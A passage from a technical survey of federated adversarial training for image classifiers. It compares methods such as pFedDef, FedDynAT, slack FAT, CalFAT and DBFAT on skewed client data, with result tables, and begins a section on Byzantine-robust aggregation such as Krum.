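Clients that train alone have different models, so attacks transfer less well between them, but they also learn from too little data. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, these clients reached only 30% clean accuracy after adversarial training. Kim and colleagues looked for a compromise in personalised federated learning, where clients train together but end up with different models.

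pFedDef builds on FedEM, which treats each client's data as a mixture of a few underlying distributions. The server keeps one shared model per distribution (three in these experiments), and each client predicts with its own weighted combination of them. pFedDef adds adversarial examples to the clients' training data. Clients with spare computing power use a larger share of adversarial examples to make up for clients with less.

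On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy against insiders from 30% to 48%, but it lowered clean accuracy by 14 points and accuracy against outsiders by 15 compared with FAT. The tradeoff was much better on CelebA, where accuracy against insiders nearly doubled and clean accuracy did not change.

Kim and colleagues measured the distance between different clients' decision boundaries in the direction of an attack. The distance was 4.5 for FedEM, 32.7 for pFedDef and zero for FAT, where all clients hold the same model. Adversarial training thus seems to push personalised models further apart, which makes it harder for an attack on one to work on another.

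This protection depends partly on the victim's mixture staying secret. The attacker already has the three shared models, and the victim's three weights add up to 1, so only two numbers are unknown. Kim and colleagues tested a version of this threat in which clients with different mixtures cooperated and averaged their perturbations. Averaging made attacks on FedEM more successful but helped little against pFedDef. A stronger test would run PGD directly on an estimate of the victim's mixture.

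A simpler option for federations that already use FAT is to let each client train a little longer on its own data after federated training ends. This brought FAT's robustness against insiders close to that of pFedDef, but clean accuracy eventually fell as the clients overfitted their small datasets.

### Why attacks transfer between similar clients

Xiong and colleagues tried to explain in August 2026 when an attack on one client's model will work on another's. They assume that clients train with FedProx. An attacker A and a victim V start a round with the same parameters. Let d_s be the distance between their parameters after s local steps. Measuring the difference in their labels by summing absolute differences, as the experiments do, the argument gives

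$$d_{s+1} \le (1 - \eta\mu + \eta h)\,d_s + \eta\,G\sum_{c}\lvert p_A(c) - p_V(c)\rvert, \qquad d_0 = 0$$

η is the learning rate, μ the strength of the FedProx penalty, h a limit on how fast the gradient changes with the parameters, and G the largest gradient. p_A(c) and p_V(c) are the shares of class c in the two clients' data. The two models move apart only because the clients have different mixes of labels. If they stay close, an example with a high loss on the attacker's model must also have a high loss on the victim's, so the attack is likely to transfer.

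The bound guarantees that similar clients have similar losses, but it does not protect clients that differ. It also ignores differences between images of the same class, so under this theory clients with the same mix of labels would have identical models. A larger μ tightens the bound, so the penalty that keeps clients from drifting apart may also help an attacker among them, a consequence that Xiong and colleagues do not discuss.

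In one study, the gap between the attacker's and the victim's losses grew with the difference in labels, with moderate rank correlations of above 0.4 on one dataset and above 0.5 on the other. Differences in data were not enough to protect undefended models.

The defence trains each client on an equally weighted sum of the clean and adversarial losses, plus the FedProx penalty. It also filters the model's input using singular value decomposition, which writes an image as a weighted sum of simple patterns. Each client learns how much to strengthen or weaken each pattern so that the model relies less on those that attacks exploit. The table gives accuracy under the basic iterative method with 100 steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255, using adversarial examples made on the attacker's local model.

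| Dataset and network | FAT, clean / attacked (%) | FAT with filter, clean / attacked (%) | Central, clean / attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID, VGG11 | 93.53 / 84.22 | 92.62 / 85.39 | 95.68 / 93.78 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID, VGG11 | 86.14 / 49.00 | 83.56 / 53.59 | – |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID, WRN28 | 74.50 / 47.38 | 77.49 / 56.45 | – |
| SVHN, IID, VGG11 | 95.69 / 54.13 | 95.67 / 61.55 | 98.33 / 93.44 |
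| SVHN, non-IID, VGG11 | 93.56 / 32.90 | 94.05 / 36.30 | – |

The filter raised accuracy under attack by 1 to 9 points and usually left clean accuracy within 3 points of FAT's, but the federated models stayed far below the central one on SVHN. Part of that gap may come from the test, because attackers can use other clients' nearly identical copies of a federated model, and a central model has no such copies.

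On non-IID data, FAT's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 84% to 49%, although theory suggests that protection should improve because clients' models differ more. The harm to training must have outweighed any reduction in how well attacks transfer. Xiong and colleagues tested only transferred examples, and a white-box attack on the filtered model could give much lower accuracy. Dang and colleagues note that stronger, adaptive attacks have defeated earlier filtering defences.

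### Vision transformers

Most FAT studies use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and can relate any patch to any other. In *Federated Adversarial Training with Transformers*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges trained 12 such models on CIFAR-10, starting from parameters pretrained on ImageNet. Five clients took part in all 50 rounds. In each round they trained for one local epoch, and half of every batch was adversarial. Training and testing both used seven-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.

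| Model (IID data, plain averaging) | Clean accuracy, ordinary training (%) | Clean accuracy, FAT (%) | Robust accuracy, FAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 97.35 | 82.73 | 35.57 |
| ViT-B | 98.71 | 96.87 | 28.01 |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 98.14 | 97.79 | 11.07 |
| TNT-S | 97.92 | 83.50 | 36.93 |

These models differ mainly in size and in how they split the image into patches. ViT-S and TNT-S lost over 14 points of clean accuracy and gained the most robustness. T2T-ViT-14, which merges neighbouring patches step by step, kept its clean accuracy but gained little robustness. ViT-B was less robust than ViT-S despite having about four times as many parameters. The choice of pretrained model therefore partly determines the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, even with the same adversarial share.

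The study has no centrally trained adversarial model for comparison, so it shows only the accuracy lost to adversarial training. The robust accuracies are the best of the 50 rounds, and Aldahdooh and colleagues treated AutoAttack as out of scope. They don't claim that transformers are better than convolutional networks for FAT, and they cite a centralized comparison in which the two were about equally robust when trained in the same way.

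Larger models also require more communication. A client training ViT-B uploads 330 MiB per round, compared with 84 MiB for ViT-S.

### Fine-tuning part of a pretrained model

Clients can avoid most of this traffic by training only a small part of the model. *Lorica*, by Qi, Xue and colleagues, uses LoRA-FA, which freezes the pretrained parameters and adds small trainable matrices beside them. For ViT-B, a client trains 1.04 million parameters instead of 84.84 million.

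Adversarial training can work well when only some of a model's parameters are trained. In a central test on CIFAR-10 using the TRADES loss, ViT-B reached 69.43% clean and 62.10% robust accuracy with LoRA-FA, compared with 64.37% and 59.02% when all parameters were trained. ResNet-18, a much smaller convolutional network, lost almost 8 points of robust accuracy with LoRA-FA. The technique seems to suit large pretrained models, which already extract useful features.

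In the federated version, clients share only the added matrices, and each keeps its own classifier (the last layer, which turns features into labels). Clients first train adversarially, then continue training a few selected layers, chosen to recover clean accuracy without losing much robustness. The method extends the same group's Sylva (2025), which lacked a defence against dishonest clients.

Qi and colleagues tested ViT-B with 15 clients whose data differed slightly. The table compares results under white-box PGD against a baseline federation that averages TRADES-trained models.

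| Dataset | FedAvg with TRADES, clean / robust (%) | Sylva, clean / robust (%) | Lorica, clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.12 / 43.39 | 59.03 / 55.03 | 60.83 / 57.52 |
| STL-10 | 42.65 / 36.50 | 49.11 / 41.48 | 52.13 / 44.07 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 74.38 / 68.68 | 80.49 / 72.40 | 81.54 / 73.92 |

Sylva and Lorica beat the baseline on both measures, and Sylva already achieved most of the gain. Each client is tested on data like its own, which gives a personal classifier an advantage that would shrink on unfamiliar inputs.

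Some other results are hard to explain. On CIFAR-10, a federation trained only on PGD examples scored higher under PGD (42.50%) than on clean images (39.25%). Lorica scored 57.52% under PGD but 54.26% under FGSM, normally the weaker attack, and 53.18% under PAP, which needs only the public pretrained model. Unless the attacks had different budgets, PGD missed adversarial examples that weaker attacks found, and Lorica's robustness is lower than its PGD score suggests.

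## Clients with different data

Each client in FAT makes its own adversarial examples, so clients with different data also train on different adversarial examples, each aimed at the weak points of that client's copy of the model. Zhu and colleagues argue that this makes client drift worse than in ordinary federated learning and makes the shared model less robust.

### How the attack pulls clients apart

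The worked example shows the effect with two clients that hold one input each. The first has (0.5, 0.2) with the label +1, and the second has (0.1, 0.6) with the label −1. Both start from θ = (2, −1) and take one step with a learning rate of 1. The table compares training on the clean inputs with training on their FGSM versions at ε = 0.2.

| Training inputs | First client's parameters | Second client's parameters | Distance between the clients | Distance the average moves |
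|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (2.155, −0.938) | (1.960, −1.241) | 0.36 | 0.106 |
| Adversarial | (2.135, −0.820) | (1.835, −1.220) | 0.50 | 0.025 |

FGSM again moves both inputs to (0.3, 0.4), but the two opposite labels now belong to different clients. The clients' models end up further apart, and their updates almost cancel when the server averages them.

After one step, the average is what central training would produce, whatever data the clients hold. This stops being true when the clients keep training before averaging. By its seventh step, the first client's second parameter has risen from −1 to just above zero. This flips the sign that FGSM follows, so from the eighth step the client lowers the second coordinate of its input instead of raising it, and trains on (0.3, 0.0). The second client's parameters keep their signs, so the two clients would now make different adversarial examples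 from the same image and label.

### What skewed data costs

Shah and colleagues measured the harm from differences in client data using five clients that each trained for one local epoch per round, on adversarial examples only. For CIFAR-10, every client received 92% of the images of two classes and 2% of the images of each other class. For EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, they lowered the 2% to 0.1%. They trained VGG-9 and a small network called Network-in-Network on CIFAR-10, and a four-layer network on EMNIST.

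| Network | Training | Central (%) | Federated, IID (%) | Federated, non-IID (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network-in-Network, CIFAR-10 | Plain, clean accuracy | 88 | 87 | 78.5 |
| Network-in-Network, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, clean / robust | 75 / 42 | 74.5 / 42 | 67 / 36 |
| VGG-9, CIFAR-10 | Plain, clean accuracy | 91 | 90 | 86 |
| VGG-9, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, clean / robust | 75 / 44 | 75 / 44 | 68.5 / 36 |
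| Small network, EMNIST | Plain, clean accuracy | 87 | 86.5 | 82.5 |
| Small network, EMNIST | Adversarial, clean / robust | 84.5 / 72 | 84 / 72 | 84 / 58 |

With IID data, federated training barely reduced accuracy. With skewed data, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks lost 6.5 to 7.5 points of clean accuracy and 6 to 8 points of robust accuracy. The EMNIST network kept its clean accuracy but lost 14 points of robust accuracy, a drop that tracking clean accuracy alone would have missed.

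Shah and colleagues say that skewed data causes a much larger drop in performance under adversarial training than under plain training. For clean accuracy, the table supports this only for VGG-9, which lost 6.5 points with adversarial training and 4 without it. The Network-in-Network model lost slightly more with plain training. Most of the extra harm is to robustness, which plainly trained models lack to begin with.

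Skewed data also slows FAT. The Network-in-Network model converged in about 300 rounds with plain training and about 800 with adversarial training. With 10 PGD steps, each batch also takes about 11 times as much computation, so a client would do roughly 29 times the computation of plain training overall.

### Measuring client drift

Shah and colleagues used SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) to measure how similarly the layers of two clients' models respond to the same inputs. A score of 1 means the layers have learned the same representation, apart from a linear change. They trained five clients for 50 local epochs per round and compared two of the resulting models. The scores were generally lower after adversarial training than after plain training, which means the models had drifted further apart. The difference was largest in the layers near the output. The first four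 layers, which extract simple features, drifted little under any method.

Zhu and colleagues used a simpler measure, the Euclidean distance between each client's parameters and the average, ‖θ_m − θ‖. On CIFAR-10 with skewed labels, the mean distance rose from 11.56 at round 10 to 23.49 at round 100. On SVHN, the distance grew with the training perturbation budget, which they varied from 1/255 to 4/255.

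Robust accuracy also fell more between the best round and the last when the training attack was stronger. Zhu and colleagues tested three CIFAR-10 models against the same attack and found a fall of 6.3 points with a training budget of 2/255, 11.2 with 4/255 and 13.1 with 8/255. This fits their account that the attack adds to the differences between clients, but it is not conclusive. A larger budget also makes training harder in other ways, and parameter distance is a poor measure of how differently two models behave.

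### Local epochs and the falling schedule

Running more local epochs per round (E) reduces the number of exchanges with the server but increases drift. Shah and colleagues found that FAT with many local epochs progressed quickly at first and came close to the final accuracy of E = 1, but its robust accuracy dropped significantly as training continued. They cite earlier work suggesting that adversarial examples from late in training matter most for the final model. If so, drift would do less harm early in training than late.

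Their method, FedDynAT, therefore starts with many local epochs and reduces the number as training proceeds. In round t, each client trains for

$$E_t = \Big\lceil E_0\,\gamma^{\lfloor t/F \rfloor}\Big\rceil$$

epochs, where E₀ is the starting number, γ the decay factor and F the number of rounds between reductions. The brackets round the result up to a whole number of epochs and t/F down. In one of their schedules, E₀ is 50, γ is 0.5 and F is 5, which gives 50 epochs for the first five rounds, then 25, 13, 7, 4 and 2, and a single epoch from round 30 on. Over 100 rounds this adds up to 575 local epochs, compared with 800 for a run of 800 rounds at E = 1, so such a schedule can save computation as well as communication.

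FedDynAT also adds a penalty from an earlier method called FedCurv. Client m minimises its adversarial loss plus

$$\lambda\sum_{j\neq m}\sum_i I_{j,i}\,(\theta_i-\theta_{j,i})^2$$

Here θ_{j,i} is the value that client j gave parameter i at the end of the previous round, and I_{j,i} is the corresponding diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly client j's predictions depend on that parameter. If I is 10 for one parameter and 0.1 for another, moving the first by 0.1 adds as much to the loss as moving the second by 1. Each client can therefore change the parameters that other clients do not need. FedProx applies the same penalty to a given change in any parameter.

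The penalty requires each client to upload its information values along with its parameters. Expanding the square shows that the server needs to send back only the shared model and two sums over clients, ΣI_j and ΣI_jθ_j. Each round then takes five model-sized messages per client instead of two, but 100 such rounds still need less than a third of the traffic of 800 ordinary ones.

The next table gives clean and robust accuracy for the Network-in-Network model with five clients. For the methods with a fixed E, Shah and colleagues tried 1, 5 and 20 epochs and reported the run with the best clean accuracy.

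| Method | 50 rounds, clean / robust (%) | 100 rounds, clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, fixed E | 67.1 / 27.8 | 64.9 / 35.0 |
| Curvature penalty, fixed E | 66.6 / 31.0 | 65.8 / 35.2 |
| Plain averaging, falling E | 66.5 / 34.8 | 66.8 / 35.0 |
| FedDynAT (penalty and falling E) | 66.6 / 35.3 | 66.8 / 35.9 |

With 50 rounds, the falling schedule for E alone raised robust accuracy by 7 points, and the penalty added half a point. The comparison somewhat favors FedDynAT, because choosing the fixed E by clean accuracy can select a run with poor robustness. FedDynAT's lead in robust accuracy was under a point with 100 rounds, and it had no lead at 50 rounds with only two clients.

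FedDynAT's main benefit is that it needs fewer rounds. It reached 66.8% clean and 35.9% robust accuracy in 100 rounds, while averaging with E = 1 took 800 rounds to reach 67.5% and 36%. On EMNIST, both methods reached 83.5% and 58%, but FedDynAT took 50 rounds and averaging with E = 1 took 150. With ten clients on CIFAR-10, FedDynAT reached 62.6% and 33.3% in 100 rounds, while the E = 1 run was at 52.7% and 31.2% after 1,400 rounds and had not converged.

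Small values of E therefore suit only federations that can run many rounds. When Zhu and colleagues cut E from 10 to 1 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD rose only from 32.58% to 33.18%. Their runs normally lasted 100 rounds, probably too few for E = 1 to show its advantage. Zhang and colleagues gave each of 100 clients 500 images from five classes. They found that both 2 and 20 local epochs converged slowly, and settled on 5.

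### Slack FAT: more weight for clients with low loss

The server can also respond to drift by changing the weights in its average. In slack federated adversarial training (SFAT), Zhu and colleagues have each client report its average adversarial loss L_m along with its parameters. The server computes n_m·L_m for every client, picks the few with the smallest values, and multiplies their weights by a factor s:

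$$\theta \leftarrow \sum_m \frac{s_m n_m}{\sum_j s_j n_j}\,\theta_m, \qquad s_m = \begin{cases}\dfrac{1+a}{1-a} & \text{for the favoured clients}\\[4pt] 1 & \text{for the others}\end{cases}$$

The slack a lies between 0 and 1, and a = 0 gives ordinary averaging. At most half of the clients can be favoured. On CIFAR-10 with five equal clients, Zhu and colleagues favoured one client per round and set a = 1/6, so s = 1.4. This raised the favoured client's weight from 20% to 25.9% and lowered the other four clients' weights to 18.5% each.

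They justify the rule as a relaxation of the min-max objective. Scaling the favoured clients' losses by 1 + a and the rest by 1 − a gives a total that can't exceed the ordinary one, because the favoured clients contribute the smaller terms. For example, if five equal clients have losses of 1, 1.5, 1.5, 2 and 2, the ordinary average is 1.6. Favouring the client with a loss of 1, with a = 1/6, lowers the objective to 1.4. Much of that decrease occurs because the new weights add up to only 0.9. When they are rescaled to add up to 1, as they must for aggregation, the value is 1.56.

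The rule rests on the intuition that when a client's adversarial loss is high, its local attack has often pulled it far from the other clients. Zhu and colleagues concede that a small loss does not always mean a small bias. Their convergence proof for the federated case assumes a strongly convex loss, which deep networks do not have, and even then it shows faster convergence only under certain conditions. The evidence for the rule is therefore mainly experimental.

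In the main experiments, five clients held CIFAR-10 data with the same kind of skew as in Shah and colleagues' study. They trained for 10 local epochs in each of 100 rounds.

| Server method | Ordinary weights, clean / PGD / AutoAttack (%) | Slack weights, clean / PGD / AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.13 / 32.56 / 29.17 | 63.36 / 37.14 / 31.66 |
| FedProx | 59.95 / 33.83 / 30.11 | 62.04 / 36.64 / 31.83 |
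| SCAFFOLD | 61.44 / 34.08 / 31.03 | 63.16 / 37.33 / 33.32 |

With FedAvg, slack weights raised clean accuracy by 5.2 points, accuracy under PGD by 4.6 and accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.5. Part of the PGD gain therefore came from PGD missing adversarial examples that AutoAttack found. On SVHN, accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 2.3 points and clean accuracy hardly changed. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack rose by only 0.2 points. In a more realistic test on CelebA with 455 clients, slack weights raised clean accuracy from 57.62% to 58.50% and accuracy under PGD from 22.20% to 24.14%.

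The gains from slack weights probably do not come from reduced drift alone. Which clients' models dominate the average seems to matter more than how far the clients move apart. With FedAvg, slack weights reduced the mean distance between the clients' models and their average at round 100 only from 23.49 to 21.86. FedProx without slack weights reduced it to 12.61, but its robust accuracy under PGD was 3.3 points lower than that of FedAvg with slack weights. On SVHN, a stronger FedProx penalty even reduced robust accuracy slightly.

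### Does slack FAT neglect the worst-off clients?

Giving less weight to clients with high losses seems unfair, because the shared model serves those clients worst. Agnostic federated learning, a method for ordinary federated learning, instead gives them more weight so that the model works acceptably for everyone.

Zhu and colleagues tested this reversed rule by setting s below 1 for the client with the lowest loss. The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under PGD.

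| Factor s for the lowest-loss client | CIFAR-10, clean / robust (%) | SVHN, clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40.47 / 24.36 | 89.46 / 58.64 |
| 0.8 | 50.45 / 27.86 | 90.03 / 64.35 |
| 1.0 (ordinary FAT) | 57.45 / 32.58 | 91.24 / 68.87 |
| 1.2 | 62.26 / 35.83 | 91.25 / 71.72 |

The reversed rule lowered both measures on both datasets. The effect is surprisingly large, since s = 0.8 only reduces one client's weight from 20% to 16.7%, yet clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 7 points. Training under skewed data seems to be fragile, and a small but persistent change in weight in either direction adds up over 100 rounds.

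The slack rule did not disadvantage any client in Zhu and colleagues' five-client tests. The favoured client changed from round to round, and every client was favoured about equally often. The gap in training accuracy between the best and worst clients was 32.23 points with slack weights and 32.40 without. On SVHN, they also tested on data held back from each client. Robust accuracy rose for all five clients, and the two with the lowest accuracy gained the most, about 1.5 points each. The CIFAR-10 results were less reassuring, because robust training accuracy rose by 2.9 points for the client that was already doing best but by only 0.6 for one of the weaker ones.

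Equal clients with two main classes each are an easy case for fairness, because no client's data is harder than the others' for long. A hospital with unusual patients or a poor scanner could have a high loss in every round, and the server would then give it less weight every time. The ranking depends on n_m·L_m, so the server can also favour a small client because it has little data. For example, a client with 1,000 examples and a loss of 2 ranks ahead of one with 8,000 examples and a loss of 0.5. Before adopting the rule, a federation should check robust accuracy for each client and make sure that no client always has its weight reduced.

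The rule also needs a change when only some clients train adversarially. A client that trains only on clean data will usually report a lower loss, so the server would favour clients that contribute no robustness. *Slack Federated Adversarial Training* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2025), a journal version of the work, extends the method to such federations with SFAT*, which aggregates clients in a hierarchy.

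### Why skewed labels give clients different targets

Slack weights treat the symptoms of skewed data on the server. Chen and colleagues look for the cause in the loss that clients minimise. They study label skew, in which clients have different mixes of classes but a given class looks the same everywhere. Bayes' rule gives the probability that client m should assign to label y for an input x:

$$p_m(y\mid x) = \frac{p(x\mid y)\,p_m(y)}{\sum_{l} p(x\mid l)\,p_m(l)}$$

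All clients share the same p(x | y), the probability of an image given its class, but they differ in p_m(y), how common each class is. Suppose a blurry photograph is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. For a client whose photographs are 90% cats, the correct probability of "cat" is 90%. For a client with 10% cats, it is 10%. Cross-entropy trains each client to predict its own correct probabilities, so even with unlimited data the clients would learn different models. Chen and colleagues prove that the variance between the clients' parameters then converges to a value above zero.

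Their method, CalFAT, adds the logarithm of each class's local frequency to the network's scores during training. With z for the list of scores on the adversarial example, the loss is

$$-\log \operatorname{softmax}_y\big(z + \log \pi_m\big), \qquad \pi_m^y = \frac{n_m^y}{n_m} + \delta$$

Softmax turns scores into probabilities, n_m^y is the number of examples of class y on client m, and the small constant δ keeps the logarithm finite when a class is missing. The client computes π_m from its own labels and does not have to share it.

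The correction accounts for local class frequencies during training. If the network gives cats and dogs equal scores on the client with 90% cats, ordinary cross-entropy gives each class a probability of 50%. Since 90% of the examples are cats, training then raises the cat score for every image. With the correction, the same scores give probabilities of 90% and 10%, which already match the client's label frequencies, so the network learns to tell the two classes apart without favouring cats in general. The shared model uses the scores without the correction, so it does not favour whichever class is common on some client.

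The correction matters even more for missing classes. With ordinary cross-entropy, a client with no truck examples lowers the truck score on every training example. With δ = 0.001 and ten classes with equal scores, the corrected probability of "truck" is about 0.1% instead of 10%. The gradient that lowers the truck score is therefore about a hundred times smaller, and the client mostly preserves what others have learned about trucks.

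Chen and colleagues prove that with this loss the variance between clients' parameters goes to zero as their data grows. The proof assumes that each client finds the best parameters for its data. In practice, clients take a limited number of noisy steps, so their models still differ, but by less.

CalFAT trains on adversarial examples only. It also changes the attack to find the input that moves the corrected prediction furthest from the prediction on the clean input, as in TRADES. The results below are for five clients with strongly skewed labels.

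| Dataset | Adversarial-only training, clean / PGD / AutoAttack (%) | CalFAT, clean / PGD / AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.96 / 26.74 / 22.47 | 64.69 / 31.12 / 22.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33.96 / 14.67 / 10.87 | 44.57 / 15.21 / 11.49 |
| SVHN | 19.55 / 19.52 / 13.64 | 84.15 / 41.68 / 32.57 |
| ImageNet subset | 30.87 / 18.40 / 11.34 | 49.89 / 19.97 / 12.30 |

On CIFAR-10, CalFAT raised clean accuracy by almost 18 points. Robust accuracy rose by 4.4 points under PGD but only 0.4 under AutoAttack. Under the C&W attack, which compares the score of the correct class with the highest score among the wrong classes, it rose from 24.38% to 24.69%. PGD follows the cross-entropy loss and is probably less effective against the corrected model.

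CalFAT's large gain on SVHN comes mostly from training successfully where other methods failed. The best of the other methods, a version of adversarial training that gives more weight to examples near the decision boundary, reached 58.41% clean accuracy and 31.63% accuracy under AutoAttack. CalFAT beat it by almost 26 points on clean accuracy but by less than one point on robustness. This is still valuable, since most methods that improve one lower the other.

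Most of this benefit comes from the corrected loss, since adversarial-only training with that loss and an ordinary attack came within one percentage point of the full method on clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD. Combining CalFAT with SCAFFOLD raised clean accuracy further, to 67.16%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell slightly, to 21.94%.

The per-class results fit the explanation. Chen and colleagues started all clients from the same trained model, trained each for one local epoch, and measured accuracy by class. With the boundary-weighted method, clients did well on their common classes, but their accuracy on rare ones fell as low as zero. With CalFAT, they did better on most classes.

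CalFAT addresses only differences in labels. When clients hold the same classes but different handwriting or image styles, as in FE-MNIST and DomainNet, p(x | y) differs between them and the correction cannot make their targets match. Chen and colleagues leave such data to future work. Their results cannot be ranked against those of slack FAT because the two studies used different networks and data splits.

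### Local losses matter more than server methods

Zhang and colleagues compared a wider range of existing options, combining five local losses with four server methods. They measured clean accuracy and the average robust accuracy over four attacks, including FGSM. The losses were plain PGD training, adversarial logit pairing, TRADES, MMA, which attacks only the examples that the model classifies correctly, and AVMixup, which trains on altered images with softened labels. The server methods were FedAvg, FedProx, SCAFFOLD and FedNova, which corrects for clients that take different numbers of local steps.

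| Local loss | IID, FedAvg, clean / robust (%) | Non-IID, FedAvg, clean / robust (%) | Non-IID, SCAFFOLD, clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 57.99 / 31.95 | 46.84 / 26.79 | 42.44 / 27.19 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 62.81 / 31.84 | 56.16 / 28.78 | 48.29 / 26.56 |
| TRADES | 64.94 / 32.93 | 60.94 / 27.06 | 59.53 / 27.78 |
| MMA | 65.14 / 30.29 | 59.69 / 28.64 | 61.53 / 28.13 |
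| AVMixup | 66.14 / 32.27 | 61.17 / 28.56 | 61.91 / 28.81 |

No combination of local loss and server method was best throughout. On non-IID data, changing the local loss under FedAvg changed clean accuracy by more than 14 points. Changing the server method changed it by less than 6 points for PGD training and less than one point for AVMixup. Robust accuracy stayed between 26.5% and 29.2% in all 20 non-IID combinations. As with CalFAT, a better local loss mainly recovered clean accuracy.

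With PGD training, SCAFFOLD did worse than FedAvg in Zhang and colleagues' experiments but better in Zhu and colleagues'. The number of clients may explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues had five clients that all took part in each round, while Zhang and colleagues sampled 10 of 100, so their clients' stored corrections were often many rounds old.

Zhang and colleagues then designed their own local loss, DBFAT. It has two parts:

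$$\rho\,L\big(f_{\text{loc}}(x_{\text{adv}}),\,y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\text{loc}}(x_{\text{adv}})\,\|\,f_{\text{glo}}(x)\big)$$

The first part is the adversarial loss of the local model f_loc, with a weight ρ for each example. For each image, the client counts the number of PGD steps d needed to fool the model and sets ρ = 1 − d/Σd, where the sum runs over the batch. Images near the decision boundary need fewer steps, so they get larger weights. For four images that need 1, 3, 6 and 10 steps, the weights are 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.50. The second part compares the local model's prediction under attack with the shared model's prediction on the clean image. Since the shared model has learned from all clients, this discourages a client from forgetting classes that it rarely sees.

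With 100 clients and unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, DBFAT reached 52.24% clean accuracy and 21.20% accuracy under AutoAttack. AVMixup, the best of the other methods, reached 48.23% and 19.43%. PGD training reached only 15.27% clean accuracy, compared with 46.84% in the earlier grid, so results on skewed data may depend heavily on the exact split.

Removing the example weights lowered DBFAT's clean accuracy from 52.16% to 48.44%, and removing the comparison with the shared model lowered it to 51.04%. The larger drop is hard to explain, because the weights barely differ in batches of ordinary size. In a batch of 32 images with step counts spread evenly from 1 to 10, the weights range from about 0.94 to 0.99.

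### Giving clients some shared data

The most direct remedy for skewed data is to make it less skewed. In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, Dang and colleagues give every client some images from a common pool. They built the pool from 1,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 training images per class, a fifth of the training set, and divided the rest among the clients so that each had only two classes. Each client then received a share of the pool and trained adversarially on its own and the shared images together. With five clients, the effect was large:

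| Share of the pool given to clients (%) | Shared images per class | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, FGSM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 26.67 | 24.54 |
| 10 | 100 | 62.40 | 50.92 |
| 40 | 400 | 70.09 | 54.79 |
| 90 | 900 | 73.31 | 56.64 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 73.77 | 56.16 |

Most of the gain came from the first 100 images per class, which then made up about a ninth of each client's training data. Beyond that, robust accuracy rose slowly and unevenly, and at a share of 80% it was only 51.51%.

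The robust scores come from the same noisy FGSM test that Dang and colleagues used for their other models, so they are probably too high. Some clean results are also odd. With ten clients and half of the pool shared, clean accuracy reached 85.04%, well above the 66.23% of ten clients with IID data and no sharing. Sharing enlarges each client's dataset as well as balancing it. Clients in this run held 9,000 images each instead of 5,000 and took more steps per round, so the benefit of balance alone is probably smaller than the gains in the tables.

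Dang and colleagues also report beating CalFAT, with 68.52% clean accuracy against 64.69%. They give their robust accuracy as 50.17% in the text and 54.66% in their table, against 35.02% for CalFAT. The CalFAT figures nearly match those Chen and colleagues published from their own experiments, which had no added noise. If Dang and colleagues copied them, the comparison is weak evidence about which method is more robust.

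Sharing data weakens privacy, the main reason for using federated learning. A model update reveals something about a client's data, but a shared image is fully visible to every client and can't be taken back. If clients contribute the pool, someone has to decide whose photographs or medical scans the others will see. Sending every client the same images is safer than giving each its own random sample, because separate samples expose more of the pool. If five clients each draw a random 10%, about 41% of the pool reaches at least one of them, compared with 10% if they all receive the same images.

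Clients can avoid sharing their own images by using public ones, as Luo and colleagues do for their adversarial examples, if public images exist for the right classes. However, public images may look different from the clients' own. Dang and colleagues drew their pool from the same source as the clients' data, which is the most favourable case. When clients differ mainly in their labels, CalFAT's correction is the better first choice because it needs no shared data. Sharing makes most sense when the clients can agree on a small set of images that are not sensitive.

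## Aggregation when some clients are dishonest

The remedies for skewed data all rely on clients to report what they computed. The server cannot check this in FAT, because it never sees a client's data or adversarial examples. With slack weights, a dishonest client could gain influence by reporting a low loss. A server that expects dishonest clients can replace the weighted average with a robust aggregation rule, which limits how far unusual updates can move the shared model.

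### Why one client can spoil an average

In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that no fixed weighted average tolerates even one dishonest client. Each update moves the average in proportion to its size, and nothing limits that size, so a client that knows the other updates can make the average equal any vector it chooses.

Suppose seven clients with equal amounts of data send gradients for the two-parameter model from the worked example, and client 7 is dishonest. Krum, the first of the robust rules, uses the last column.

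| Client | Gradient | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.05, 0.03) | 0.0069 |
| 2 | (−0.10, 0.05) | 0.0027 |
| 3 | (−0.08, 0.04) | 0.0024 |
| 4 | (−0.09, 0.06) | 0.0035 |
| 5 | (−0.07, 0.02) | 0.0048 |
| 6 | (−0.11, 0.04) | 0.0039 |
| 7 (dishonest) | (0.90, −0.50) | 4.94 |

The six honest gradients average to (−0.083, 0.040). Including client 7 changes the average to (0.057, −0.037), so the server would move both parameters in the wrong direction.

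Rejecting huge updates stops only crude interference. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that a few bad updates of moderate size are hard to detect and can do significant damage. They also note that crashes and faulty hardware, not just malicious clients, can cause bad updates.

### Krum, trimmed mean and Bulyan

Krum, the rule of Blanchard and colleagues, uses only the update that lies closest to its neighbours. With M clients, of which at most f are dishonest, the server gives each update u_m the score

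$$s(m) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(m)} \lVert u_m - u_j \rVert^2$$

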